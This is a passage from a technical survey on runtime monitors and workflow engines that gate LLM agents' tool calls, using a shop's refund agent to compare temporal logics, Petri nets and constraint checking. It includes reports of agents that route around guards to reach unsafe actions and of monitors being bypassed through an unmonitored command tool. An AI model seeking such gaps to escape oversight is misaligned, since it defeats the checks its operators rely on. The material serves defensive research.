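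Progression can detect a violation late. ContrAgent declares a rule permanently violated when the remaining formula simplifies to "false", but some unsatisfiable formulas do not simplify to "false". Suppose a contract requires a notification after every refund and forbids notifications after the agent closes the ticket. If the agent closes the ticket and then proposes a refund, the remaining formula would include F N ∧ G ¬N (a notification eventually occurs, and no notification ever occurs). No continuation can satisfy both parts, but a simplifier that treats them separately will keep both, and the refund will be allowed. A fully built automaton would detect the violation immediately, because each state's label takes into account every state reachable from it.

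### Testing a call before it runs

ContrAgent intercepts each tool call after the model requests it and before it runs, which is known as gating. It provisionally adds the call to the trace, updates its counters, evaluates the predicates and progresses every formula. If the call would permanently violate a rule, ContrAgent rejects it and removes it from the trace. If a rejected refund stayed in the trace, it would count as the single refund that the policy allows, and response(R, N) would require the agent to announce a payment that never happened.

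The gate has to allow calls that leave a rule temporarily violated. Every refund leaves response(R, N) violated until the notification follows, so a gate that required every rule to be satisfied at each step would block every refund.

Each contract also specifies how to handle a rejected call. ContrAgent blocks the call by default, but it can instead redirect it to a safe alternative or escalate it to a human. The model receives a structured message that names the contract, briefly explains the problem and, where possible, suggests the next action. One example from Xiao and colleagues is "the action issue_refund was rejected: call check_policy first". The model then chooses again with this message in its context.

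A helpful message does not ensure that the agent finishes its task. In Xiao and colleagues' healthcare tests, some agents that received the message did not retry, although they were free to. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that blocking unsafe actions is not enough to ensure that tasks are completed safely.

ContrAgent also checks the results of tool calls before passing them to the model and can withhold them. Withholding a result can keep malicious text in a web page away from the model, for instance, but it cannot reverse a payment that the tool has already made.

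### Agent-C: a solver query and a second attempt

Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, checks each proposed call with the logic solver Z3 instead of using automata or progression. It translates the specification into first-order logic, then adds the proposed call and the record of the run so far, including tool results and the database values it read before each call. Z3 determines whether all these conditions can be true together, that is, whether at least one completion of the run would satisfy the specification.

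Kamath and colleagues considered requiring every completion to satisfy the specification, but rejected this as too strict because a possible future violation may never happen. Agent-C therefore refuses a call only if the resulting verdict, of the four, would be permanent violation. ContrAgent applies the same standard to each contract separately. Agent-C checks all the rules together in one query, so it can also refuse a call that would leave each rule satisfiable on its own but not all of them at once.

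The solver can return "yes" based on an optimistic future, such as one in which a supervisor grants an approval that the real supervisor would refuse. When the solver cannot settle a query, the algorithm is cautious and discards the call, as it does for any answer except "yes".

After rejecting a call, Agent-C makes the model generate another. In one test, a customer wants to return a digital camera, and the model proposes opening her order before identifying her. DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge, lets this call through. Agent-C finds that no way of completing the call can make up for the missing identity check, so it discards the call and steers the model towards identifying the customer first.

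How Agent-C regenerates a call depends on its access to the model. With an open-weight model, which an organisation can run on its own computers, Agent-C can read the probabilities of all possible next tokens and control the generation directly. It has the model produce the tool's name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C deletes and regenerates only that argument. When the call is complete, Agent-C checks it with the solver. If the solver rejects the call, Agent-C goes back to the point just before the tool's name and tries again, penalising repeats of the same violation. The model does not have to process the conversation again.

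Providers of closed models do not reveal all these probabilities. For such models, Agent-C requests a complete call, checks it and, if it fails, sends the entire prompt again, so each failed attempt adds to the tokens the model must process. Only the open-weight version of Agent-C relies on token-level control of the model, although Xiao and colleagues describe Agent-C in general this way.

Both versions stop after a fixed number of attempts. Agent-C then substitutes a call to a harmless tool, *emit_error*, which puts an explanation into the conversation for the model's next turn. ContrAgent sends its explanation after the first rejected call.

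### What a monitor can enforce by refusing

ContrAgent and Agent-C can block an agent's actions, but they leave it to the model to initiate them. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) established what this kind of control can achieve. Schneider's monitor observes a program's steps and terminates the program if the next step would violate a policy. It has no information about what the program will do later.

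Schneider derived three conditions that a policy must meet for such a monitor to enforce it. The policy must judge each run without comparing it with other possible runs. Once the beginning of a run violates the policy, no continuation may repair the violation, because the program might stop at that point. Every violation must become apparent after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and informally they require that nothing bad ever happens.

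Precedence(A, R) is a safety property. A violation occurs at an identifiable refund, so a monitor can prevent it by refusing that refund. Response(R, N) fails the second condition because ⟨V, L, A, R⟩ violates the constraint, but a later N repairs the violation. Terminating the agent after the refund would only make the violation permanent. A monitor that can only refuse actions would have to refuse every refund to guarantee that none goes unannounced. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces a weaker one, but may forbid acceptable runs. Refusing every refund would be an extreme case of this.

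Schneider illustrates the limit with a seller whose customer has paid for a service. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing. The policy "payment guarantees service" is not a safety property, so no monitor of this kind can enforce it.

Schneider also asked whether telling the program that a step is forbidden, and letting it choose another, would help more than terminating it. This does not make any more policies enforceable. ContrAgent's messages and Agent-C's repeated attempts may therefore make a notification more likely, but they cannot guarantee one.

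Even for safety properties, the monitor must observe every relevant action. Schneider's example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. Similarly, if the refund agent also has a tool for running arbitrary commands, it could contact the payment service directly, and the monitor would record a command instead of R. The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor's records.

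### Unfinished obligations at the end of a session

ContrAgent handles some obligations during the run. A rule such as chain response(R, N) requires a particular action immediately after its trigger. As soon as ContrAgent accepts the refund, it tells the agent to call N and rejects any other call. Schneider places the same restriction on the seller, and the agent, like the seller, can still avoid the required action by stopping.

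Plain response(R, N) permits other actions between R and N, so ContrAgent cannot intervene before the end. When the agent wants to finish, ContrAgent lists the open obligations and prompts the agent to fulfil them. If the agent ends the session anyway, no later action can fulfil them, and "violated for now" becomes a definite failure.

Agent-C runs a similar check when the model produces ordinary text instead of a tool call, using the solver to determine whether the run may end there. If it may, Agent-C delivers the text and records a safe ending. Otherwise, it records an error ending, which means some required calls may be missing. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run with a safe ending complies with the specification. The theorem does not cover a run in which the agent pays a refund and then stops despite failing this check, because that run does not get a safe ending.

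Developers also have to decide what counts as the end of a session. Kamath and colleagues' formal description treats any plain-text reply as the end. Taken literally, this means that an agent that pays a refund and then asks the customer which email address to use for the notification has ended the session too early. For a conversation, running the final check when the customer leaves or the ticket closes would make more sense.

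### Deadlines and obligations that depend on others

Adding a deadline to an open-ended obligation sets a point at which it definitely fails if unmet. If the shop requires a notification within two actions of a refund, the agent may do one other thing first, and after that the gate can reject everything except the notification. Schneider considers a limit counted in steps enforceable because a monitor can always stop the program before the count runs out. This works only if stopping satisfies the policy, and it does not satisfy a rule written with the strong "next", which requires another step to occur.

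A limit in hours is harder to enforce, because a monitor can stop the agent but not the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick or a failed login. It compares a policy that forbids logins for three time units after a failure with one that requires a delivery within three time units of a request. Both are safety properties. A monitor can enforce the first by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. It cannot enforce the second, because it has to accept the first three ticks while the delivery may still come, and then it cannot prevent the fourth.

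By the same reasoning, the shop's monitor can enforce "no refund within 24 hours of a failed identity check", but it can only detect a breach of "notify the customer within 24 hours of a refund". Detection is still useful because an employee can then send the overdue message. The monitor needs a timer to detect the breach, and Basin and colleagues allow it to generate its own clock ticks.

Like clock ticks, other people's actions are outside the monitor's control. Precedence(A, R) remains enforceable if the supervisor is on holiday, because the gate holds back the refund. But the gate cannot enforce a rule that every request for approval must be followed by an approval, because neither the agent nor the monitor can make the supervisor answer. The shop can divide this rule into duties the agent can perform, such as asking a second supervisor after a day without a reply and then telling the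 customer about the delay. In a related example from Basin and colleagues, an administrator changes users' permissions. A monitor on another part of the system cannot prevent the change, but it can permit or refuse later actions according to the new permissions.

### How a workflow engine differs

A workflow engine starts the notification itself, without waiting for the agent to propose it. In the simple refund net, firing R places a token in front of N, and the engine then starts N. Google's refund graph likewise starts the email step after a payment, so no language model decides whether that step begins.

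The engine can do this because the designer has already decided what comes next. Response(R, N) leaves open when the agent sends the notification and what else it does first, so it relies on the agent to cooperate. A workflow engine can't make other people act any more than a monitor can. If the next task belongs to a supervisor, the engine can assign it and send reminders, but the case will wait until the supervisor responds.

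Basin and colleagues mention later models of enforcement, by Ligatti and others, in which the monitor can insert actions as well as suppress them. Such a monitor could do the job of a workflow engine for one obligation by sending the notification itself when the agent tries to stop after a refund, if it can determine the recipient and the text.

### Several agents without a common log

The methods so far assume a single trace that records every action in order. Agents that run separately and exchange messages may not have such a trace when they make a decision, because news of an event takes time to arrive. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) therefore evaluates a rule only over events visible to the deciding agent, which are those it performed earlier or has learned about through a chain of messages.

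Bollig's example is a team that reviews changes to software. A TestRunner agent tests a change, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer decides whether to merge it into the main code. The Committer may merge only if each reviewer's latest visible state concerns the current version of the change, and if no failure, critical finding or new review is visible after the pass or clearance. The logic expresses the second condition with the operator "since", which applies to past events much as "until" applies to future ones. If either condition fails, the workflow can block the merge or refer it to a human.

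Suppose the TestRunner reports a pass, then finds a fault and sends a failure report that is still in transit when the Committer decides whether to merge. A monitor with a complete log of messages in the order they were sent would block the merge. Under Causal Past Logic, the rule is satisfied and the Committer may merge, because the failure report has not yet reached the Committer.

To evaluate such rules, each agent keeps a table with one row for every agent in the workflow. Each row contains a count of that agent's visible events, which parts of the rules were true or false at the latest visible event, and any data the rules need. Each message carries the sender's table. The recipient copies the rows in which the sender's count is higher, so a delayed message cannot overwrite newer information. In the code review example, the table adds about 1.2 kilobytes to each message. Bollig proves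 that the computed verdict always matches the meaning of the rule over the visible events, and provides a version of the proof in the proof checker Lean.

A merge can be wrong despite the proof, as with the faulty change in the example. An organisation that cannot accept this risk has to make the Committer wait for a message that rules out further failures, such as a final report from the TestRunner after all its checks. The requirement is then an ordinary precedence constraint on events the Committer can see, but the Committer will wait indefinitely if the TestRunner never sends the report.

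## What each form can express, and what it permits by omission

Monitors and workflow engines can enforce only the rules that someone has written down, so it matters what each form lets an author write. Forms can differ in which sets of traces they can define, how long the descriptions get, and what the agent may do if the author forgets something. Workflows and constraints are fairly close on the first two. The third matters more for the refund agent, because the shop's four constraints allow it to pay a customer whose identity it never checks.

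### Which sets of traces each form can define

The table lists the forms from weakest to strongest. From the second row on, the form in the row above cannot express the example.

| Form | Sets of traces it can define | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declare's standard templates | Some of the star-free sets | No refund without an earlier approval |
| LTLf | All star-free sets | Two approvals for each refund |
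| LDLf, and Petri nets with a limit on tokens | All regular sets | An even number of calls to a tool |
| Petri nets without a limit on tokens | All regular sets and some others | Never more refunds than approvals so far |

De Giacomo and Vardi bring together older results that establish exactly what LTLf can express. It defines the same sets of traces as first-order logic over finite traces, which can express statements such as "for every step with a refund, there is an earlier step with an approval". These sets are called star-free because each can be built from single actions using "or", "followed by" and "anything except", without the star that stands for unlimited repetition in regular expressions. Allowing the star gives the larger class of regular sets, all of which finite automata can recognise.

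LTLf cannot count modulo a fixed number. Suppose the refund agent has a tool H that toggles a hold on the customer's account. The agent must leave the hold as it found it, so it must call H an even number of times. No LTLf formula can express this requirement. On traces that consist only of H, the steps differ only in their distance from the end, and each "next" operator can look only one step further ahead. A formula with n "next" operators is therefore either true on all such traces longer than n steps or false on all of them. With fewer than six of these operators, a formula cannot be true for six calls and false for seven.

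The shop can avoid the problem by giving the agent separate tools for switching the hold on and off, because response(on, off) then requires every switch on to be followed eventually by a switch off. It can also record the state of the hold at each step, as Xiao and colleagues do with other data, and require the hold to be off at the end. De Giacomo and Vardi also list strict alternation between two conditions as beyond LTLf, but this is so only if both conditions can be true at the same step. LTLf can express alternation between two different tools.

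De Giacomo and Vardi's own logic, linear dynamic logic over finite traces (LDLf), adds regular expressions to the temporal operators and reaches all regular sets. Its formula ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the trace, starting at the current step, matches the expression ρ and leads to a point where φ is true. The rule about the hold becomes

⟨((¬H)\*; H; (¬H)\*; H)\*; (¬H)\*⟩ end

where the semicolon means "followed by", the star means "any number of times" and *end* is true once the trace is over. The expression matches any number of pairs of H, with other actions anywhere around them. (The translation from regular expressions printed in the 2013 paper stops one action too early, so its formula for traces of even length accepts those of odd length. Letting the expression run past the last action repairs this.)

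The extra power does not make the logic harder to analyse in the worst case. For both logics, deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows polynomially with the formula's length, though the time may grow exponentially. Plain regular expressions can describe the same sets of traces, but they have no direct way to write "not" or "and", which rule authors often need. If these operators are added, the time needed for the analysis can outgrow any fixed tower of exponentials.

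What a Petri net can express depends on how many tokens can accumulate in its places. If every place has a limit, the net has finitely many states and works like a finite automaton. Conversely, a designer can turn any finite automaton into a net with one place per state and a single token. The transitions need labels, because several of them may stand for the same action. *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets* (2024) treats an unlabelled net as the special case in which every transition has its own label.

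A Petri net with no limit on the number of tokens in a place can count. If each approval adds a token to a place and each refund removes one, the agent can never pay more refunds than it has received approvals, however many approvals it collects in advance. A finite automaton can't enforce this rule, because it would need a separate state for every possible number of unused approvals. *Coverability, Termination, and Finiteness in Recursive Petri Nets* (2021) gives a net whose traces don't even form a context-free language. The context-free languages include all the regular sets and some others, such as the set of all correctly nested brackets. A shop would hardly need this power, since LTLf can express the refund rule if the shop allows at most five unused approvals at a time. Soundness also excludes nets like the refund net, because unused approvals would remain when the case ends, and Barbaro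 and colleagues note that sound workflow nets define only regular sets.

Barbaro and colleagues also prove a stronger result. If a workflow net is sound and never has more than one token in a place, its language is star-free, so LTLf can express it. The proof treats every transition as a different letter, but an agent's trace records tool names. A workflow can enforce the hold rule with two transitions that both call H, one moving the token from p to q and the other moving it back, and an exit only from p. LTLf can express this rule if the trace records the transitions as H1 and H2, because they then alternate. If the trace records both as H, the rule requires an even number of H calls, which LTLf cannot express. To use the result on agents, a developer should therefore log which transition made each call.

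### What Declare's templates leave out

Declare's standard templates cover only part of LTLf, mainly because each applies to the whole trace. Alman and colleagues point out that Declare cannot require an action at least twice in each round of a loop, because "at least two" counts over all rounds together. Suppose an agent handles several refunds in one session and needs two approvals for each. The template is satisfied if the agent gets two approvals for the first refund and one for the second. LTLf can express the actual rule, most easily with operators that look backwards:

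G(R → Y(¬R S (A ∧ Y(¬R S A))))

Y means "at the previous step" and S means "since". The formula requires at least two approvals, at separate steps, before each refund, and both must come after any previous refund.

Alman and colleagues tested how much of ordinary workflow modelling the templates can capture, using sequence, parallel branches, exclusive choice and inclusive choice, in which one or more branches run. Each pattern had four versions: it had to occur once, could be skipped, could repeat, or could be either skipped or repeated. They placed each version inside a larger loop, drew it as a Petri net and generated an artificial log of the sequences it allowed, up to a limit on repetitions. They then collected every constraint that all traces in the log satisfied and checked whether the constraints together described the original behaviour.

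The standard templates succeeded in nine of the sixteen cases: all four sequences, all four exclusive choices and the simplest form of parallelism. Adding two templates that each relate three actions raised the total to fourteen. One of them, interposition(a, b, c), forbids c after a until b has happened. The other keeps parallel branches in step by comparing how often their actions have occurred. The two remaining failures were inclusive choices that can repeat. If both branches start and one finishes, the constraints allow that branch to run repeatedly while the other is incomplete.

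Barbaro and colleagues nevertheless translate every sound net of the kind they study using three templates. They allow a set of actions in place of a single one, and they name the silent transitions, which route tokens without performing an action. Alman and colleagues use silent transitions, which do not appear in their logs, to make steps optional or repeatable. What constraints can express therefore depends partly on what the system logs.

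### Choices that a trace does not record

Two workflows can accept the same traces and still treat customers differently. In one, the decision whether to refuse a refund comes right after the identity check, before anyone has seen the order, and the order is looked up either way. In the other, the decision comes after the order lookup. Both accept only ⟨V, L, A, R, N⟩ and ⟨V, L, N⟩, so the trace does not show when the decision was made. It also does not show whether the language model, a line of code or an employee made it.

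For the same reason, constraints on traces cannot guarantee that an action is available. De Giacomo and Vardi note that logics of this kind describe the runs that happen, not those that were possible. They can require that an action happen only when its precondition holds, but not that the action be available whenever it holds. Suppose customers must always be able to ask for a human. If no customer asks, the trace looks the same whether or not the option existed. A workflow graph shows which moves are available at each point, so a designer can check such a rule there. Barbaro and colleagues' translation preserves these choice points because it names every transition. The two lookups in the first workflow would appear as L1 and L2, so the trace would show which one was chosen.

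### How long the description gets

Workflows are best suited to fixed sequences. The five refund steps require a net with six places and five transitions. In Alman and colleagues' analysis, the same kind of sequence becomes an alternate succession constraint from each step to every later one. Alternate succession(a, b) requires a and b to alternate, starting with a and ending with b. Five steps produce ten of these constraints, plus one that prevents the agent from starting over by forbidding V directly after N. Twenty steps would produce 191 constraints in total.

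Much of this is redundant, and Alman and colleagues did not prune it. The refund sequence needs only five of the ten alternate successions: the four between neighbouring steps, and the one from V to N that prevents a second round from starting before the first finishes.

Barbaro and colleagues need only one constraint per place. For the refund sequence, the six are "at most one V", alternate precedence for (V, L), (L, A), (A, R) and (R, N), and end(N), which requires the last action to be N. Alternate precedence(a, b) requires an a before the first b and another between each b and the next. This matches a place between two transitions, where a adds a token and b must consume one each time it fires. A nonempty trace must end with N, so it needs an R before the N, an A before the R, and so on back to the single V. Only ⟨V, L, A, R, N⟩ and the empty trace satisfy all six constraints.

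When a place has several exits, the constraint takes them as a set. If the agent can seek approval or refuse after the lookup, alternate precedence(L, {A, N1}) lets it do only one of these for each lookup. The total length of the constraints grows in proportion to the number of arrows in the net. Barbaro and colleagues applied the method to nets derived from twelve real event logs, and the largest, with 200 transitions and 123 places, took about 12 milliseconds. With suitable templates, a strict procedure therefore does not need a disproportionate number of constraints.

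However, the translation does not carry over the closed-world reading, because it assumes that the net's transitions are the only actions. If the agent later gets a tool for paying store credit, the original workflow blocks it, but the six constraints allow it anywhere except as the last action. To preserve the prohibition, someone has to add a constraint banning the new tool.

Loose processes reverse the comparison, at least for models that list every state. Each independent precedence constraint doubles the number of situations to keep apart, which is why ten of them needed 1,025 states in a single automaton. A flowchart without parallel branches would grow in the same way. A Petri net can avoid this growth by giving each constraint its own branch, with one place for "not yet" and another for "done", so that just over thirty places are enough for all ten. The net stays this small because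 the ten constraints share no actions. When constraints share actions, a direct construction may need a separate copy of an action for each combination of states.

A monitor can keep ten separate automata of three states each, but it will then miss conflicts between the constraints. Synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, uses a similar division. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) splits a long formula into parts small enough to convert one by one, and stores large automata in less space by encoding their states as bits instead of listing them.

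The size of a rule's automaton also depends on whether the rule looks forward or back. Ordinary LTLf looks forward from the first step, and the deterministic automaton for a formula with n parts can have on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. Pure-past logic looks back from the last step, so response(R, N) becomes ¬(¬N S R), meaning that the trace does not end with a refund still waiting for its notification. A monitor only has to remember whether each part of the formula was true at the previous step, so it needs at most 2ⁿ states. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows that this exponential saving does not reduce expressive power. However, whoever writes the rule has to use the pure-past form from the start, because translating between the two forms can itself take exponential effort (*LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, 2024).

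### Ten permitted orders, three of them dangerous

The four constraints allow ten of the 120 orders that use each tool once. They require V before L, and A before R before N, but do not restrict how the two sequences are interleaved. There are ten ways to interleave them while keeping the order within each.

The agent pays before the identity check in three sequences, ⟨A, R, V, L, N⟩, ⟨A, R, V, N, L⟩ and ⟨A, R, N, V, L⟩. The policy required an identity check before the order lookup, and its author probably assumed that the lookup would come before the payment. Nobody wrote precedence(V, R), which would require the identity check before the payment, so a monitor reports every constraint as satisfied.

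Adding that constraint removes the three sequences, but in four of the remaining seven the agent still pays before it looks up the order. Further constraints narrow the choice until only the strict sequence is left.

| Constraint added | Orders left | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original four) | 10 | |
| precedence(V, R) | 7 | Paying before the identity check |
| precedence(L, R) | 3 | Paying before the order lookup |
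| precedence(V, A) | 2 | Approval before the identity check |
| precedence(L, A) | 1 | Approval before the order lookup |

The shop surely wants the first two additions, though precedence(L, R) alone would be enough, since the lookup already requires the identity check. Whether it wants the last two depends on how the supervisor works. If approval doesn't depend on the order record, precedence(L, A) only makes the customer wait.

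Counting only complete orders understates the problem, because constraints also allow the agent to leave tools out. If it may use each tool at most once, there are 326 possible traces, including the empty one, and 50 of them satisfy the original four constraints. Fifteen of those 50 contain a refund. In six of the fifteen, the agent issues the refund without first checking identity, and in the shortest of these, ⟨A, R, N⟩, it never checks identity.

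A workflow can contain the same mistake. Suppose the designer draws two parallel branches, one with V and L and the other with A, R and N, and joins them at the end. This net accepts the same ten complete orders, including the three dangerous ones, because it lacks an arrow corresponding to the rule missing from the constraints. It still requires the identity check at some point, so it rejects ⟨A, R, N⟩. Under its closed-world reading, the net rejects runs with missing steps or unknown tools, but it accepts any order between steps on different parallel branches.

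*Declarative Process Specifications* (Di Ciccio and Montali, 2022) illustrates the usual argument for constraints with a diagram of all possible traces. In the diagram, the workflow permits a small part of the acceptable region, while the constraints permit far more of it and no unacceptable traces. The refund example shows how much this result depends on whoever writes the constraints having thought of every rule. The original four constraints permit many of the traces that the workflow wrongly excludes, but they also permit some unacceptable ones.

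The five tools form ten pairs. The strict sequence fixes the order of every pair, while the four constraints fix the order of four, including A before N, which follows from the rules for refunds. The other six pairs are open, and the model doesn't show whether the author left them open on purpose. In a workflow, an arrow from L to A looks the same whether company policy requires that order or the designer simply had to put one of them first, so anyone who later wants to relax the procedure has to find out which arrows are required.

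To look for missing constraints, an author can take each tool that does something irreversible and ask whether each other tool must come before it. For the refund tool this takes four questions, and asking them would have exposed both gaps. The exercise gets longer as the agent gains tools, since a sixth tool adds five pairs and a twentieth adds nineteen. It finds only missing orderings, so it would not reveal, for example, that the agent had verified the wrong customer.

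### Blocking legitimate cases

A strict workflow has the opposite problem of rejecting acceptable behavior. Suppose the agent tells a customer that it has received the request and confirms the payment later. The trace ⟨V, N, L, A, R, N⟩ satisfies all the constraints so far, including the two that the shop should add, but the five-step workflow rejects it at the second action.

Barbaro and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they examined 975 building-permit applications from a Dutch municipality. They used a standard algorithm to derive a workflow net from the records, then translated the net into 129 constraints, 77 of which were violated by at least one application. One constraint allowed officials to set a decision status only after creating a permit decision or coordinating the application. Three applications violated it, apparently because they needed no permit and officials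 had therefore skipped the usual steps. An engine enforcing the net would have stopped all three applications.

The 77 violated constraints don't measure how often workflows block legitimate work. The net came from an algorithm that ignores how often each step occurs, and Barbaro and colleagues attribute some of the worst violations to this. A careful designer might have drawn a better model, but could easily have overlooked three applications in 975.

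Constraints can also be too strict. If the first call to R fails because the payment provider returns an error, the customer receives no money, but a second call would still violate "at most one R". The constraint therefore blocks the retry, just as the workflow does.

Blocking a legitimate case usually has different consequences from permitting a harmful one. A blocked refund leaves a customer waiting, but the customer is likely to complain, and an employee can then correct the model. A wrongly permitted refund takes money that the shop may not get back, and the monitor raises no alarm because the agent has broken no written rule. There are exceptions. In Google's refund graph, ineligible customers never receive an email, and nobody may notice that omission for a long time.

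An agent blocked by one rule may also look for a path that no rule covers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of customer-service agents in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. According to the survey, this result comes from a single study and needs replication. If it is replicated, someone writing rules cannot assume that an agent will miss a gap just because reaching it takes an unusual route.

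This favours a closed-world default for tools that move money or have other effects that are hard to undo, and an open-world default for tools that only read information. Both notations allow this. Alman and colleagues write that when a system can observe behaviour outside its specifications, someone has to decide whether to allow it, forbid it or extend the specifications. With constraints, the shop can ban every new tool until an employee has compared it with the existing ones. The courier search could then go into use without further rules, while the store credit tool would first need rules requiring the same identity check, order lookup and approval as a refund.

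## Constraints that contradict each other

Each rule the shop adds to close a gap interacts with the rules already in place. Two rules that make sense separately can together forbid something the shop needs, although it appears in neither rule. The table shows four faults that can result, with examples from the refund tools and C, the tool that pays store credit.

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
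| Inconsistency | precedence(A, R), not-coexistence(A, R) and existence(R) | No trace satisfies all the rules |
| Dead activity | precedence(A, R) and not-coexistence(A, R) | Some traces satisfy the rules, but none of them contains R |
| Hidden dependency | response(R, N) and at most one N | R can occur, but not after N |
| Runtime conflict | response(A, R) and not-coexistence(R, C), after ⟨A, C⟩ | The rules now both require and forbid a refund |

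A runtime conflict arises when a run breaks a hidden dependency. The two rules in the last row together imply that an approval and a store credit payment cannot occur in the same run. Neither rule contains that restriction by itself, so the agent can get the approval and pay the credit without permanently violating either one, but it can then no longer satisfy both.

### A limit on notices that blocks refunds

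Suppose customers complain about too many emails, and the shop adds the rule "at most one N". If the agent sends a notice and then pays a refund, response(R, N) requires another notice after the refund, but the new rule forbids it. Together, the two rules imply negative response(N, R), meaning that no refund may follow a notice.

All ten complete orders that the original policy allows also satisfy the new rule, because each contains only one notice, which comes after the refund. Testing routine runs would therefore not reveal the problem. But an agent now breaks the policy in less direct cases, such as when it acknowledges the request before dealing with it, as in ⟨V, N, L, A, R, N⟩, or when it refuses a refund, notifies the customer, then receives the missing receipt and pays after all.

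The outcome for the customer depends on the gate. ContrAgent checks each contract separately, so after ⟨V, N, L, A⟩ it allows the refund, because a later notice could still satisfy response(R, N). It then rejects that notice because it exceeds the number allowed, and at the end of the session it prompts the agent for the same notice again. A gate that tests all the rules together, as Agent-C does, refuses the refund. Neither gate produces what the shop wanted, since the customer gets either a refund without a confirmation or no refund.

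Some hidden dependencies are useful, such as the one that prevents refunds before the identity check if the shop uses precedence(V, L) and precedence(L, R). Alman and colleagues give an example in which the constraint response(B, K) requires a K after every B, while a separate Petri net lets K happen only once. If the run starts with K, B can no longer happen. Someone who reads only the constraints cannot find this dependency, because the limit on K is in the net.

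### Full compliance without a single refund

Many companies separate duties so that whoever approves a payment does not also make it. An author who can refer only to actions might write this as not-coexistence(A, R). Together with precedence(A, R), this rule makes refunds impossible, because every refund needs an earlier approval and every approval rules out a refund. The traces ⟨V, L, N⟩ and ⟨V, L, A, N⟩ still satisfy both rules, so the set is consistent and the monitor reports full compliance.

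The gate's messages would only confuse the agent. If the agent proposes a refund without an approval, the gate rejects the call and may suggest getting one. Once the agent has the approval, the gate rejects the refund because an approval exists.

Researchers sometimes call this fault an inconsistency. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) gives two examples of inconsistent sets. One combines not-coexistence(a, b) with coexistence(a, b), which requires that a and b both occur or both be absent. The other combines response(a, b), response(b, c) and not-coexistence(a, c), and the paper describes this inconsistency as hard or even impossible for people to spot. But any trace with neither a nor b satisfies both sets, so a plain consistency test would pass them even though they contain dead activities.

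### Testing the rules before use

A plain consistency test checks whether any trace satisfies all the constraints together. Many policies pass trivially, because the empty trace violates only rules that require an action unconditionally, such as existence(N). A set without such rules passes even if its rules conflict severely.

Adding a requirement and testing again is more useful. To find out whether refunds are possible, the author adds existence(R). If no trace satisfies the extended set, R is dead. Checking five tools this way takes five tests.

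Checking pairs of tools can reveal hidden dependencies in the same way. The formula F(N ∧ X F R) requires a refund after a notice, and no trace can satisfy it together with response(R, N) and "at most one N". The five tools make 20 ordered pairs, and the author can review the ones that fail and decide which restrictions the shop intended. Some clashes involve three or more actions, so the author should also keep a list of complete runs that the shop needs, including the awkward ones, and check each against the rules.

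The consistency test is PSPACE-complete for LTLf in general. *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2024) notes that a satisfiable formula with n subformulas has a satisfying trace of at most 2ⁿ steps, so a program may have to search for very long traces.

Some restricted sets of constraints are much easier to check. If a set contains only precedence constraints, a program can start a list with the actions that need no predecessor, then keep adding actions whose predecessors are all on the list. Any action that never joins the list is dead, meaning it can never happen. Suppose a privacy rule allows an order lookup (L) only after an approval (A), written precedence(A, L), while the supervisor approves nothing before the lookup, written precedence(L, A). Neither L nor A can join the list, and neither can R, which needs A. Finding dead actions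 is harder when rules offer alternatives, such as an email check or a postcode check, and also forbid some actions from occurring together, because the program may have to try many combinations.

A small policy is easy to check. The joint automaton for the four original refund constraints, for example, has nine states. A tool is dead if none of its transitions lies on a path from the start to an accepting state, so a program can find every dead tool by searching this one graph.

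### Finding the rules responsible

An author with fifty rules also needs to know which of them contradict each other. *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (Roveri, Di Ciccio and colleagues, 2022) defines an unsatisfiable core as a subset of the constraints that no trace satisfies together. A core is minimal if removing any one constraint makes the rest satisfiable, and minimum if no other core is smaller.

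Suppose the shop has adopted both the separation of duties and the circular rules about lookups and approvals. The author adds existence(R) to test whether refunds are possible and finds two minimal cores:

- precedence(A, R), not-coexistence(A, R) and existence(R)
- precedence(A, R), precedence(A, L), precedence(L, A) and existence(R)

The author doesn't need to change the rules about notices, since they appear in neither core. Deleting not-coexistence(A, R) would resolve the first core, but the second would still make refunds impossible.

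Ielo and colleagues wrote a program that lists all the minimal cores. It first looks for minimal sets of constraints that no trace of length k or less satisfies, starting with k = 1. A separate solver then checks whether any longer trace satisfies each candidate set. If one does, the program raises k to that trace's length and searches again.

The researchers tested the program on 2,079 unsatisfiable formulas with a limit of five minutes each, and it found every minimal core for 1,273 of them. Some formulas had too many cores for anyone to read. In one family, the 33 formulas that the program finished had 121,704 cores in total. In several other families, no core had more than two constraints. The formulas come from standard collections for testing solvers, so these results are a poor guide to how many cores a company's policy would have.

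Finding a single core is often quick, but the result may include rules that don't contribute to the contradiction. Roveri and colleagues compared four algorithms, and the fastest returned the smallest core in only about half the cases. When a policy has several inconsistencies, its author may also want to know which to repair first. *Measuring Inconsistency in Declarative Process Specifications* (2022) proposes a measure of their severity.

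ContrAgent applies these methods to a whole library of rules. Xiao and colleagues test whether a single trace can satisfy the assumptions and guarantees of all the contracts. They add basic arithmetic, such as that a count of at most five cannot exceed seven. If no such trace exists, ContrAgent uses Ielo and colleagues' program to list the minimal cores. It doesn't report a conflict when the assumptions in a core exclude each other, because those contracts never apply at the same time.

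The policy that makes refunds impossible would pass this test because ⟨V, L, N⟩ satisfies all its rules. The limit on notices would also pass. The trace that satisfies all the rules may depend on customers and employees acting in ways that suit them. Determining whether the agent can comply whatever other people do is harder, and is a synthesis problem.

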